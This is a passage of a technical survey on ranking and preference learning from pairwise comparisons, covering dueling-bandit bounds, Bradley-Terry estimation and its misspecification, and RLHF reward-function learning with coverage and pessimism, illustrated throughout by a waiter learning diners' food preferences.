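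The table shows how the number of comparisons grows with $K$ when the learner accepts small errors. A near-best option is one that no other option beats by more than $\epsilon$, and a ranking only has to be right about pairs whose gap is larger than $\epsilon$. The results come from *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017) and *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018).

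| Assumption | Near-best option | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | $K$ | $K\log K$ |
| Strong transitivity | $K$ | At least $K^2$ |
| Medium transitivity | $K$ | At least $K^2$ |
| Weak transitivity | At least $K^2$ | At least $K^2$ |

The growth rates in the first row match those for a diner with a fixed error rate, but the number of comparisons still has an inverse-square term. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) puts the number of comparisons needed to find a near-best option on the order of $(K/\epsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

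A simple case shows why ranking can take so many duels without the triangle inequality. On a menu of 100 dishes, every duel is a coin flip, except that curry beats soup nine times in ten. This satisfies strong transitivity if curry is ranked first and soup last. A correct ranking must put curry above soup, but the waiter can learn this only by trying that pair, which is one of 4,950. The triangle inequality rules out this menu, because curry and soup are each evenly matched with salad and so would have to be evenly matched with each other. A near-best dish is still easy to find, since every dish except soup qualifies.

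Under weak transitivity, finding a near-best dish can be just as hard. Suppose each dish beats the one directly below it nine times in ten, and all other duels are so close that the waiter can't tell them from coin flips. Only the top dish is near-best, since every other dish loses badly to the one directly above it. The dish directly above could be any of the other 99, so the waiter may have to test a dish against all of them to find it, and this moves him only one place up the order. Medium transitivity rules this menu out, because each dish would also have to beat the one two places below it nine times in ten.

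The difference between strong transitivity and its two weaker versions matters even more when estimating the whole matrix. According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the best achievable error shrinks roughly as $1/K$ under strong transitivity, while meaningful estimation is impossible under the weaker versions.

### When no option beats all the others

If a group prefers curry to soup, soup to salad and salad to curry, there is no Condorcet winner. Researchers have proposed three other goals, which require very different numbers of comparisons.

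A Copeland winner is an option that wins the most pairwise contests. There is always at least one, but finding it can require nearly every comparison, even without noise. Suppose a waiter is looking for a Copeland winner among 101 dishes, and each dish would beat exactly 50 others. To be certain that curry is a winner, he must ask about every pair that doesn't include curry, because reversing any one of those results would give another dish 51 wins. That is 4,950 of the 5,050 pairs. With $K$ options, the number of questions needed in the worst case grows as $K^2$.

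Regret can grow more slowly than that. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proves a lower bound that again grows as $\log T$, with a constant that depends on the matrix. It defines an option's regret as the number of contests it loses beyond the number the winner loses, divided by $K - 1$, the number of contests each option has. When all the dishes have almost the same number of wins, the learner may need on the order of $K^2\log T$ duels, but each adds only about $1/K$ to the regret, for a total on the order of $K\log T$.

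A Borda winner always exists, and identifying it takes relatively few comparisons. Each duel between an option and a random opponent directly samples that option's Borda score, so the problem reduces to an ordinary bandit. Falahatgar and colleagues (2017) showed that, with no assumptions about the preference matrix, the number of comparisons grows as $K$ for finding an option with a near-best Borda score and as $K\log K$ for ranking all the options.

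The Borda winner may not be the option people would choose in a direct vote. Suppose curry beats each of 99 other dishes 51% of the time, while soup loses narrowly to curry and beats each of the rest 90% of the time. Curry is the Condorcet winner, but soup has a much higher Borda score. Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner for search engines because users who compared it directly with the Borda winner would choose it. The case for soup is stronger if the waiter doesn't know who will come next or what else will be on offer.

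Borda regret is also higher than one would expect from the number of comparisons needed to identify the best option. To learn a dish's score, the waiter must serve it with randomly chosen dishes, many of them bad, so he incurs regret while learning. If he does this for $N$ rounds, his estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that error adds regret in each remaining round. His total regret over $T$ rounds is about $N + T/\sqrt{N}$, which is lowest when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the regret is on the order of 10,000. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves that $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, in a model where $d$ features describe each pair of options. The regret in that model is on the order of $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$.

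A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that wins at least half the time against any single option. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. If curry beats soup 60% of the time, soup beats salad 70% of the time and salad beats curry 80% of the time, the lottery picks curry with probability 1/3, soup with probability 1/2 and salad with probability 1/6. Each dish's weight is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. A small error in estimating any win rate therefore changes the lottery, and no finite number of duels can identify it exactly.

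Two standard bandit algorithms can find an approximate lottery by playing against each other, with each choosing one of the two options in every duel. Each one's regret over $T$ rounds is at most on the order of $\sqrt{TK\log K}$, even against an opponent that keeps adapting. After on the order of $(K\log K)/\epsilon^2$ duels, the average of their choices is a lottery that loses to no option by more than about $\epsilon$. This takes far fewer duels than measuring all the pairs, but the group has to accept a meal chosen at random.

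### Identifying the winner: the bounds of 2026

Until recently, theorists knew the regret of looking for a Condorcet winner much more precisely than the number of duels it takes to identify one. The best general guarantee was on the order of

$$H = \log(1/\delta)\sum_{i \neq 1}\frac{1}{\Delta_{1i}^2},$$

which is the cost of comparing the winner with every other option. This is optimal if the winner is also every other option's strongest opponent, as it is under strong transitivity. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, found the right answer for other matrices, up to logarithmic factors.

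Their method can rule out an option using any opponent that beats it. It uses duels for exploration, which finds a strong opponent for each losing option, and for certification, which confirms those defeats with the required confidence. If option $i$ loses to $s$ others by a gap of at least $g$, finding one of them takes on the order of $K/(s g^2)$ duels, and confirming the defeat takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/g^2$. Requiring a very strong opponent reduces the number of duels needed for certification but may lengthen the search, because there are fewer such opponents.

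Suppose curry beats each of 999 other dishes only 51% of the time, but each of those dishes loses nine times in ten to 100 of the others. At a 5% failure rate, $H$ is about 30 million duels. The new formula gives about 81,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If each dish instead had only one strong opponent, the formula would give about 6.3 million, nearly all for exploration. The exploration term grows as $K^2$, for the same reason that the near-best dish took so many duels to find under weak transitivity.

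Saad and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds. Both results concern the number of duels that is enough in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs. The average number of duels can be up to $K$ times smaller when $\delta$ is very small, so a developer who budgets for the average may run out of answers in an unlucky run.

### Too many options to list

All of these bounds grow at least in proportion to $K$, so the methods are unusable when the options are all possible replies to a question. A contextual dueling bandit avoids this by describing each option with $d$ features and learning a utility function of those features. In each round the learner sees a new context, such as a user's request, and picks two options for it. Their utilities determine each option's chance of winning, usually through a Bradley-Terry-style curve, so there is always a best option.

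The regret in these models usually grows as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$ because the bounds must hold however small the gaps are. A gap of $\Delta$ adds at most $\Delta T$ to the regret if the learner never detects it, and about $\log T/\Delta$ if the learner does. The regret is largest, at about $\sqrt{T\log T}$, when these two amounts are equal.

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) covers cases where answers arrive late. If utility is a weighted sum of the features, the regret is on the order of $d\sqrt{T}/\kappa$, apart from some other factors, where $\kappa$ is the lowest slope of the curve that turns differences in utility into probabilities. The number of options doesn't appear in this expression. But a small $\kappa$ can make it very large, and the curve is almost flat when one option is much better than the other. If utilities range from -5 to 5, the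 difference can be as large as 10, where the slope is about 1/22,000.

This factor of 22,000 seems unnecessary, since a learner who wants the best option shouldn't need to know exactly how bad the worst ones are. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) removes it from the main term of the regret bound. The proof separates rounds in which the learner's estimates are nearly right from rounds in which they are far off. When the estimates are nearly right, only the slope for options of similar utility matters, and it is close to its maximum of 1/4. Rounds with large errors can occur only a limited number of times, because each one gives the learner a lot of information. The small slope still appears in the bound on the number of these rounds, so it affects the total regret but no longer multiplies $\sqrt{T}$. With utilities between -5 and 5, $T$ has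 to be very large before the improved term dominates. The result also covers utility functions that are not weighted sums, with a bound that depends on how complex the class of functions is.

If the learner assumes only that similar options have similar utilities, the costs are far higher. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) gives an algorithm for this case with a regret on the order of

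$$T^{(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)},$$

where $d_z$, the zooming dimension, measures how quickly the number of separate near-best regions grows as the learner looks more closely. When $d_z = 0$ this is $\sqrt{T}$. When $d_z = 10$, bringing the average regret per duel down to 0.1 takes about $10^{12}$ duels, ignoring constants. With a weighted sum of 10 features, and ignoring constants and the slope, it takes about 10,000.

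## Assumptions that cut the number of comparisons, 2011 to 2019

Describing dishes by a few features made some of the regret bounds independent of the number of dishes. With features, learning a full ranking can also take far fewer comparisons, at least if the diner answers reliably.

Suppose the waiter has a map of the menu, with similar dishes close together. The diner has an ideal point on the map, and she prefers whichever of two dishes is nearer to it. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how many questions it takes to learn her ranking when the map has $d$ dimensions. They assumed that the waiter knows where every dish is and that her answers always agree with the distances, so the only unknown is her ideal point.

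### How a map rules out rankings

On a two-dimensional map, the points equally far from curry and soup form a straight line. If the diner prefers curry, her ideal point is on curry's side of that line. A menu of $n$ dishes has $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own line, and these lines cut the map into regions. Two ideal points in the same region are on the same side of every line, so they produce the same ranking. The number of possible rankings therefore equals the number of regions.

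With four dishes on a one-dimensional map, the lines are just six midpoints, which cut the map into 7 pieces. Only 7 of the 24 rankings are possible. A two-dimensional map allows 18 of them, and a three-dimensional one allows all 24. For a long menu, $N$ cuts through $d$-dimensional space produce about $N^d/d!$ regions, so the number of rankings is about

$$\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\,d!} .$$

For 10,000 dishes and 10 dimensions, the base-2 logarithm of this count is about 234, or 266 with the cruder estimate $n^{2d}$. If every ranking were possible, the counting bound would be about 118,000 comparisons.

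Much of the saving comes from knowing the exact positions. An organizer who knows only the order of 1,024 dishes from mild to hot may need 1,023 comparisons to learn a diner's single-peaked ranking. If he also knows how spicy each dish is, and the diner always prefers the dish closer to her ideal spiciness, at most 523,777 rankings are possible and 19 comparisons are enough. He sorts the midpoints of all the pairs and does a binary search for her ideal point, each time asking about the pair whose midpoint is in the middle of those remaining.

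### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

In two or more dimensions, the waiter can't always find a question that halves the possibilities. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm instead takes the dishes in random order and pairs each new dish with every earlier one. The waiter asks about a pair only if its line cuts through the region where the ideal point must be, because otherwise the answer is already certain.

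He needs to ask fewer questions about each new dish as the ranking grows. Once he has ranked $k$ dishes, they divide the map into about $k^{2d}/(2^d d!)$ regions, and a new line passes through only about $k^{2(d-1)}/(2^{d-1}(d-1)!)$ of them, up to a constant. If all rankings are equally likely, the line cuts the right region with probability equal to the ratio of these numbers, about $2d/k^2$. The new dish forms $k$ pairs with the earlier ones, so it needs about $2d/k$ questions on average. On a two-dimensional map, the thousandth dish needs an average of about 0.004 questions, ignoring the constant, whereas binary insertion would need about 10. The total for the whole menu is on the order of $d\log n$. In simulations with 100 dishes and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the counting bound.

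This is an average, and the worst case is far higher. Even in two dimensions, some menus have a region with $n-1$ sides. The waiter has to check every side to be sure that the ideal point is in that region, because the point could be just across any side he skips. With 10,000 dishes, this takes 9,999 questions. The average is also taken over equally likely rankings, although a small region of the map may contain very few people's ideal points. Jamieson and Nowak show that if no ranking is more than $c$ times as likely as it would be if all rankings were equally likely, the average grows by at most a factor of $c$.

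Choosing pairs at random loses nearly all of the saving. Each region has at least $d$ sides, and only the pair that produced a side can distinguish the region from its neighbour across it. A random list therefore identifies the ranking only if it includes all of those pairs. If the list contains a fraction $f$ of all the pairs, the probability of this is at most about $f^d$. In 10 dimensions, a random half of the pairs identifies the ranking less than once in 1,000 tries, and an even chance of identifying it requires about 93% of the pairs. For 10,000 dishes that is about 46.6 million questions, and the waiter could have worked out nearly all of the answers from the others.

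The loss is much smaller if he will accept a few mistakes. Jamieson and Nowak also prove that if he correctly ranks $m$ randomly chosen dishes, any ranking of the whole menu consistent with the map and his ranking of those dishes misorders only a fraction of all pairs on the order of $d/m^2$. He could therefore print all 4,950 questions about 100 of the 10,000 dishes in advance and, ignoring constants, misorder about one pair in 1,000.

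When answers are wrong at a fixed rate and repeating a question gets a fresh answer, asking each uncertain question several times raises the average number of comparisons to the order of $d\log^2 n$. If the diner repeats her mistakes, the waiter can use other dishes to decide between curry and soup. He asks her to compare each with a set of dishes that may lie between the two, and counts how many of those dishes give comparisons that support each order. This fails when too few dishes lie between them, so the algorithm leaves some dishes out of the ranking.

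Jamieson and Nowak tried this version on 100 sounds whose similarity people had judged. The algorithm ranked the other sounds by their similarity to a given one, using maps with two and three dimensions. It requested 14.5% of the comparisons with the two-dimensional map and 18.5% with the three-dimensional one, and its rankings disagreed with 31% and 29% of people's judgements. The maps themselves disagreed with 23% and 21%, so skipping most of the comparisons added only about 8 percentage points. However, they had built the maps from the same similarity judgements, and the count of requested comparisons leaves out the judgements needed to build them.

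### Estimating utilities from a fixed list of pairs

The Bradley-Terry model needs only a utility for each dish, not a map. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) asked how accurately one can estimate these utilities from $T$ answers to a list of pairs fixed in advance. They measured accuracy by the minimax error, which is the error of the best method on the utilities that are hardest for it. With a well-chosen list, the total squared error over all $n$ utilities is on the order of $n^2/T$, and no list achieves a better rate.

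The average squared error per dish is therefore on the order of $n/T$. The constant is about 2 when the dishes are evenly matched and the list covers every pair equally, so estimating the utilities of 100 dishes to within about 0.1 takes 20,000 answers. The bound also requires a known limit on how far apart the utilities can be. Without one, the worst-case error is infinite, because a dish that wins every time could be better by any amount.

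Shah and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at the same rate with numeric ratings or pairwise comparisons, even though a rating conveys more than one bit. The better choice between them depends only on how noisy a single answer is. Asking people to pick their favourite from a small group also leaves the rate unchanged.

### A chain and a star

The waiter's choice of pairs matters because the comparison graph has to be connected. This graph has a dot for each dish and a line between any two dishes he compares. If no line joins the starters to the desserts, he can't tell how the two groups compare.

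Suppose the waiter can get 9,900 answers about 100 dishes. He could arrange the dishes in a chain and ask about each neighboring pair 100 times. Or he could ask 100 times about curry and each of the other 99 dishes, which makes the graph a star. Both plans use 99 pairs. If the dishes are nearly equal in quality, 100 answers about a pair estimate the difference in utility with a standard error of about 0.2. In the star, at most two such differences separate any two dishes, so the standard error is at most $0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$. To compare the two ends of the chain, the waiter has to add up 99 differences, and the standard error grows to $0.2\sqrt{99} \approx 2$. A difference of 2 corresponds to winning 88% of the time, so he could easily conclude that one of two equally good dishes is much better than the other.

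| Plan for 9,900 answers | Largest standard error between two dishes | Growth of the total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, 100 answers per pair | 2.0 | Between $n^3/T$ and $n^4/T$ |
| Star, 100 answers per pair | 0.28 | $n^2/T$ |
| All 4,950 pairs, 2 answers each | 0.20 | $n^2/T$ |

The waiter would need about 490,000 answers on the chain to match the star's accuracy. The growth rates in the table come from Shah and colleagues, whose upper and lower figures for the chain differ by a factor of $n$. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) treats the graph as an electrical circuit. If every compared pair is a one-ohm resistor, the relative error in the dishes' strengths grows as the square root of the resistance between them. The ends of the chain are 99 ohms apart, while no two dishes in the star are more than 2 ohms apart.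 The result applies when each compared pair has many answers, and it matches the lower figure for the chain, $n^3/T$.

The star works poorly if curry is much better than everything else, because curry then wins nearly every comparison and the answers provide little information. At a utility difference of 4, each answer provides about one-fourteenth as much information as at a difference of zero. Comparing every dish with a few varied opponents avoids this.

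The waiter can simply choose the pairs at random, but then needs on the order of $n\log n$ of them. With 150 random pairs from 100 dishes, about five dishes never come up. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) proved that slightly more than $n\log n$ answers are enough. Their method sends an imaginary walker from dish to dish. The more often a dish has beaten soup, the more likely the walker is to move to it from soup. If the win rates are accurate, the walker moves from soup to curry as often as from curry to soup, so the share of time spent at each dish is proportional to that dish's strength. For a chain, their bound on the error grows as $n^2$. Hendrickx and colleagues reduced this to $\sqrt{n}$.

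Statisticians are still refining these estimates. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory for cases where the numbers of options and comparisons both grow without limit.

### What the Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Since the model is such a strong assumption, a waiter who can choose his questions as he goes ought to need far fewer of them if it holds. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, proved that usually he doesn't. They first analyzed a method that assumes nothing about the win probabilities and ranks dishes by Borda score, the probability of beating a random opponent. In each round, it compares every dish whose place is still uncertain with a random opponent. Once a dish's confidence interval is far enough from those of its rivals, the method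 fixes its place and asks no more on its behalf. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between dish $i$'s score and the nearest other score, a full ranking takes about

$$\log(n/\delta)\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

comparisons, apart from constants and a very slowly growing factor.

Heckel and colleagues then proved that a method designed for the Bradley-Terry model also needs at least a constant times $\log(1/2\delta)\sum_i 1/\Delta_i^2$ comparisons, provided that all the win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Assuming the model can therefore reduce the number of comparisons by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor. Suppose curry's score is just above soup's, by a gap of $\Delta$. Slightly lowering curry's utility would reverse their order, but it would change only the win rates in comparisons that include curry, each by about $\Delta$. By the inverse-square rule, the waiter needs on the order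 of $1/\Delta^2$ of those comparisons to detect the change. Assuming the model doesn't reduce this number, because curry can have any utility under it.

The model greatly reduces the number of unknown win probabilities, but a Borda ranking of 100 dishes depends on only 100 scores anyway, and the waiter can measure those directly by comparing each dish with random opponents. This is also why the result is compatible with the bounds for dueling bandits, where dropping assumptions raised the number of comparisons needed for a ranking from about $K\log K$ to $K^2$. Those rankings had to agree with the majority on each individual pair, which a Borda ranking need not do.

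According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, the best achievable error in estimating the win probabilities themselves also shrinks at the same rate under strong transitivity alone as under Bradley-Terry, although the best estimate is harder to compute. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) showed that when the pairs are chosen at random in advance, counting each dish's wins identifies the top $k$ with as few comparisons as any method, up to a constant factor.

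Choosing each question based on earlier answers can reduce the number of comparisons much more than assuming the model does. If the scores are evenly spaced, finding the top $k$ of $n$ dishes takes on the order of $n^2$ comparisons with adaptive questions and $n^3$ without, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adaptive methods need fewer because most dishes are far from the boundary between the top $k$ and the rest, so they can stop asking about those dishes early.

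The exception is a diner who hardly ever makes mistakes. Sorting methods then need on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons to find her favourite, while the method of Heckel and colleagues needs on the order of $n^2\log n$, because it picks opponents at random and so makes poor use of her reliable answers. In their simulations with ten items, their method needed fewer comparisons than two methods that rely on stronger assumptions, except when some win probabilities were close to 1.

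### Why the map still helps

Jamieson and Nowak's saving is far more than logarithmic, but they make different assumptions. The waiter with a map has to find only $d$ coordinates, which determine the whole ranking. When the diner picks curry over soup, her answer narrows down her ideal point and so may settle the order of two desserts. Under Bradley-Terry, each dish has its own utility, so the waiter learns nothing about a dish he never asks about. Linear reward models in RLHF save comparisons in the same way as a map, by assuming that a few weights determine the value of every response.

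The geometric result also depends on reliable answers, or at least on error rates below a fixed limit. A map reduces how much the waiter has to learn, but it doesn't make close pairs easy to tell apart. If the diner were more likely to be wrong about dishes at nearly equal distances from her ideal point, an exact ranking would again require on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ answers to settle a pair with a gap of $\Delta$.

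### Confidently wrong

Suppose a group of diners prefers curry to soup 60% of the time, soup to salad 70% of the time and salad to curry 80% of the time. The waiter asks 10,000 questions about each of the first two pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model. He multiplies the odds, 1.5 and 2.33, and concludes that curry beats salad at 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time. His 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.7% to 78.8%, but the true figure is 20%. Asking more questions about the same two pairs would only narrow the interval, because its calculation accounts for noise in the answers and assumes the model is correct.

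The waiter can't tell from his data that the model is wrong. A chain of $n$ dishes has $n-1$ pairs, and the model has $n-1$ utility differences to fit to them, so it fits any win rates perfectly. The same is true of a star, even though a star keeps the estimation error low. To test the model, the waiter needs pairs that close a loop. The odds around a loop should multiply to 1, but here they multiply to 14. Ten questions about curry and salad would usually reveal the problem.

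*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) examines the Elo system, which is based on the Bradley-Terry model and updates a player's rating after each game. Real games did not follow a Bradley-Terry model with fixed strengths, yet Elo and similar ratings predicted the next result in chess, tennis, Go and several other games better than more complex systems did, probably because a simple model has fewer numbers to estimate. But good predictions on average don't guarantee a correct ranking, especially among close competitors.

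Heckel and colleagues tested how well methods that rely on the model work when it is slightly wrong. They took a Bradley-Terry model of ten items and replaced a fraction of its win probabilities with random numbers. The two methods from the earlier comparison were supposed to fail at most 10% of the time, but small changes made them fail far more often and need many more comparisons. The method without assumptions still met its guarantee. Heckel and colleagues acknowledge that the other two were not designed for such data, but a developer who collects real answers doesn't know in advance whether they will fit the model.

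Robotics researchers face the same problem when they rank control policies by comparing trials. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) set out to rank policies by average score and found that the Bradley-Terry model tends to give a definite ranking but can have a high error rate when trials are few. More trials reduce errors due to chance, but a policy with a lower average score can still win most of its comparisons. If one policy always scores 0.85 and another scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, the second wins 70% of the comparisons with an average of only 0.7. The model would describe that win rate correctly, and the mistake would be to treat a higher win rate as a higher average score.

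## Learning a reward function from comparisons, 2017 to 2026

A language model writes its replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token replies, so a bound that grows with the number of options is useless here. Developers instead learn a reward function that can score replies nobody has compared.

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that software could learn Atari games and simulated robot movement from people's preferences between short clips of its behaviour, according to Chen and Tan's *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*. OpenAI used the same idea in 2022 for its language model InstructGPT, fitting the reward function to labelers' rankings of several responses to each prompt.

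Theorists usually study a simpler version in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features:

$$r(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a).$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the response, $\phi(s,a)$ is a vector of $d$ features describing them, and $\theta$ contains the weights. The features usually come from the language model with its last layer removed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the inner product of $\theta$ and the difference between their features. Every comparison is therefore a noisy measurement of the same $d$ weights, whichever responses it involves, so the bounds depend on $d$ rather than the number of responses. This setup also assumes that all annotators share one set of weights.

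### How accurately comparisons determine the weights

The standard estimate, called maximum likelihood, is the set of weights $\hat\theta$ that makes the observed answers most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded its error. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in the $i$th of $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

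$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big((\hat\theta-\theta)\cdot x_i\big)^2 \;\leq\; C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the mean squared error in the predicted difference in reward, averaged over the pairs that people compared. Noise in the answers can push the estimate off course in only $d$ independent directions, and each adds about $1/n$ to the error.

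The number $\gamma$ is the lowest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the differences in reward that can occur. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, it is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2R}+e^{-2R}}.$$

(Zhu and colleagues state their lemma with $R$ in place of $2R$, but their proof uses $2R$ because two rewards in that range can differ by $2R$.) The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is about 91 when $R = 1$ and about 485 million when $R = 5$.

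InstructGPT's developers also fitted the features along with the reward, so their reward function was not a weighted sum of fixed features. For such functions, Zhu and colleagues' bound has an extra term that does not shrink as $n$ grows, and they left open whether it can be removed.

### Coverage

A learned reward function can have a small average error on the pairs that people compared and still lead to a bad choice. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example, which we restate in terms of food. A dish can be fried or not, and served with or without lemon. Frying lowers the diner's reward by 1 and lemon raises it by 0.1, so the best dish is unfried with lemon.

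The waiter asks $n-1$ times whether she prefers the fried dish with or without lemon, and only once whether she prefers the plain fried dish or the plain unfried one. She picks the fried one with probability 27%. If she does, the waiter infers by maximum likelihood that she likes fried food and serves her a fried dish, which is worth at least 1 less to her than the best dish. More questions about lemon don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

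The estimation bound still holds in this example. If the estimated effect of frying is off by 2, the squared error of one comparison out of $n$ rises by 4. With 1,000 comparisons, the mean squared error rises by only 0.004.

Coverage measures how well the data test the differences that matter for the final choice. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the comparisons, and let $v$ be the features of some reference option. The coverage coefficient of the best option $a^*$ is

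$$\Lambda = \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\phi(a^*)-v\big)\big\| .$$

Up to a constant, $\Lambda^2/n$ is the variance of the estimate of how much better the best option is than the reference. If the reference is the plain unfried dish, the best dish differs from it only by the lemon. The waiter has asked about lemon $n-1$ times, so $\Lambda$ is about 1. He has asked about frying only once, so the corresponding value for the effect of frying is $\sqrt n$.

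### Why pessimism helps

Pessimism lets the waiter use what the data cover. He lists all the weights that are plausible given her answers. For each dish, he finds the lowest reward relative to the reference that any of these weights give it, and he serves the dish whose lowest reward is highest. The fried dishes score low because she may well hate frying. The unfried dish with lemon gets nearly 0.1 once he has asked about lemon often enough, and the plain unfried dish gets exactly 0.

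Zhu and colleagues proved that a pessimistic choice loses at most on the order of

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

compared with the best option. If $\Lambda$ grows as $\sqrt n$, the two cancel and the guarantee is empty. They also proved that no method can do better than the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ in the worst case, so pessimism is optimal up to a constant when the range of rewards is fixed.

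Pessimism works well only if the reference is close to a good option. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common option in the data as a rule of thumb. In their example, that is the plain fried dish, which appears in every comparison. Relative to that dish, one answer is too little evidence to justify leaving out the frying, so the waiter would serve the fried dish again with lemon added.

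Developers already use a rough form of pessimism when they penalize the trained model for moving far from the original one. Zhu and colleagues see their result as justifying this penalty, because the comparisons mostly cover responses that the original model was likely to write. Without enough of a penalty, the true reward can rise and then fall as training continues, a pattern that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022.

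With 4,096 features, $\Lambda = 2$ and a loss of 0.1, the worst-case bound of $\Lambda^2 d/0.1^2$ is about 1.6 million comparisons, ignoring constants. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues put the feedback used to train InstructGPT at around 30,000 pieces. The two figures are compatible because the bound applies to the least favourable weights and features. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

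### Fewer questions than trials

A robot learning to walk may need millions of trials, and a standard learning algorithm requires a reward after each one. A person supplying every reward would have to watch every trial. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed how to avoid this with an interface between the person and the algorithm.

The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit her answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new trial, the interface checks whether these functions nearly agree on the difference in reward between that trial and a fixed reference trial. If they do, it returns that difference without asking her. If they don't, it repeatedly asks her to compare the two trials, estimates the difference from how often she prefers each one, and discards the functions that don't fit the estimate.

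Each time the functions disagree, her answers rule out a good part of the set, so this can happen only a limited number of times. A quantity called the eluder dimension measures that limit. It is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which knowing the earlier answers still leaves the next one in doubt, and for a weighted sum of $d$ features it is on the order of $d$. The total number of questions is therefore on the order of

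$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $\alpha$ is again the lowest slope of the curve and $g$ is the largest error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The number of trials is the same as if the rewards were free, and it does not appear in the formula.

The reduction saves human effort when the reward is much simpler than the environment. Suppose an environment has 10,000 states, 10 possible actions in each, and 10 steps per trial, and people compare single steps whose rewards are between 0 and 1. If the reward has 10 features, the bounds for the standard method that Wang and colleagues use in such environments give nearly 400 times as many trials as questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if every combination of state and action has its own unrelated reward, $d$ is 100,000 and the bounds give about 260,000 times as many questions as trials.

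It also needs an independent answer each time it repeats a question. With 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the interface asks about each selected pair on the order of 100,000 times. No single person would give that many independent answers, so the developer would need a new annotator for nearly every answer, and all the annotators would have to share the same reward function.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the noise must have a known form. If people always choose the better trial, their answers reveal only the order of the trials, which may not be enough to choose between policies with uncertain results. The same problem arises if the curve linking reward differences to win rates is unknown, even if there are only two candidates.

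### Choosing when to ask

In a contextual bandit, the learner can use fewer comparisons by requesting them only for prompts whose best response is still uncertain. The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues keeps every function that fits the answers so far and lists the responses that at least one of these functions ranks first. If the list contains a single response, the algorithm uses it without requesting a comparison. Otherwise, it picks two responses from the list and requests a comparison between them.

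Let $\Delta$ be the smallest lead that the best response has over any other, for any prompt. Sekhari and colleagues summarize the number of questions over $T$ prompts as on the order of

$$\min\left\{T,\ \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 10,000 questions, however many prompts arrive. The full theorem also multiplies this by $A^3$, where $A$ is the number of responses available for each prompt, and by the cube of a parameter that grows in proportion to $d$ when the reward is a weighted sum. The bound is then $A^3 d^5/\Delta^2$, which is 80 million questions even with only two responses per prompt.

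The dependence on $\Delta$ is optimal for methods whose regret is always at most on the order of $\sqrt{AT}$. Sekhari and colleagues proved that any such method must sometimes ask on the order of $A/\Delta^2$ questions. It is unclear whether the high powers of $A$ and $d$ are necessary.

In a real stream of prompts, some will have two nearly tied responses, and even one such prompt makes $\Delta$ tiny. A second version of the theorem allows near-ties but adds a term that grows with the square of their number. Among a million prompts, about 1,000 near-ties are enough to make the bound no better than asking every time, ignoring the factors already mentioned.

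Sekhari and colleagues use the same method to learn from an expert who compares possible actions at each step of a task. The learner can outperform the expert, because the expert may recognize which of two moves leads to a better position even if she wouldn't have thought of the better move herself.

### What an answer reveals about a large difference

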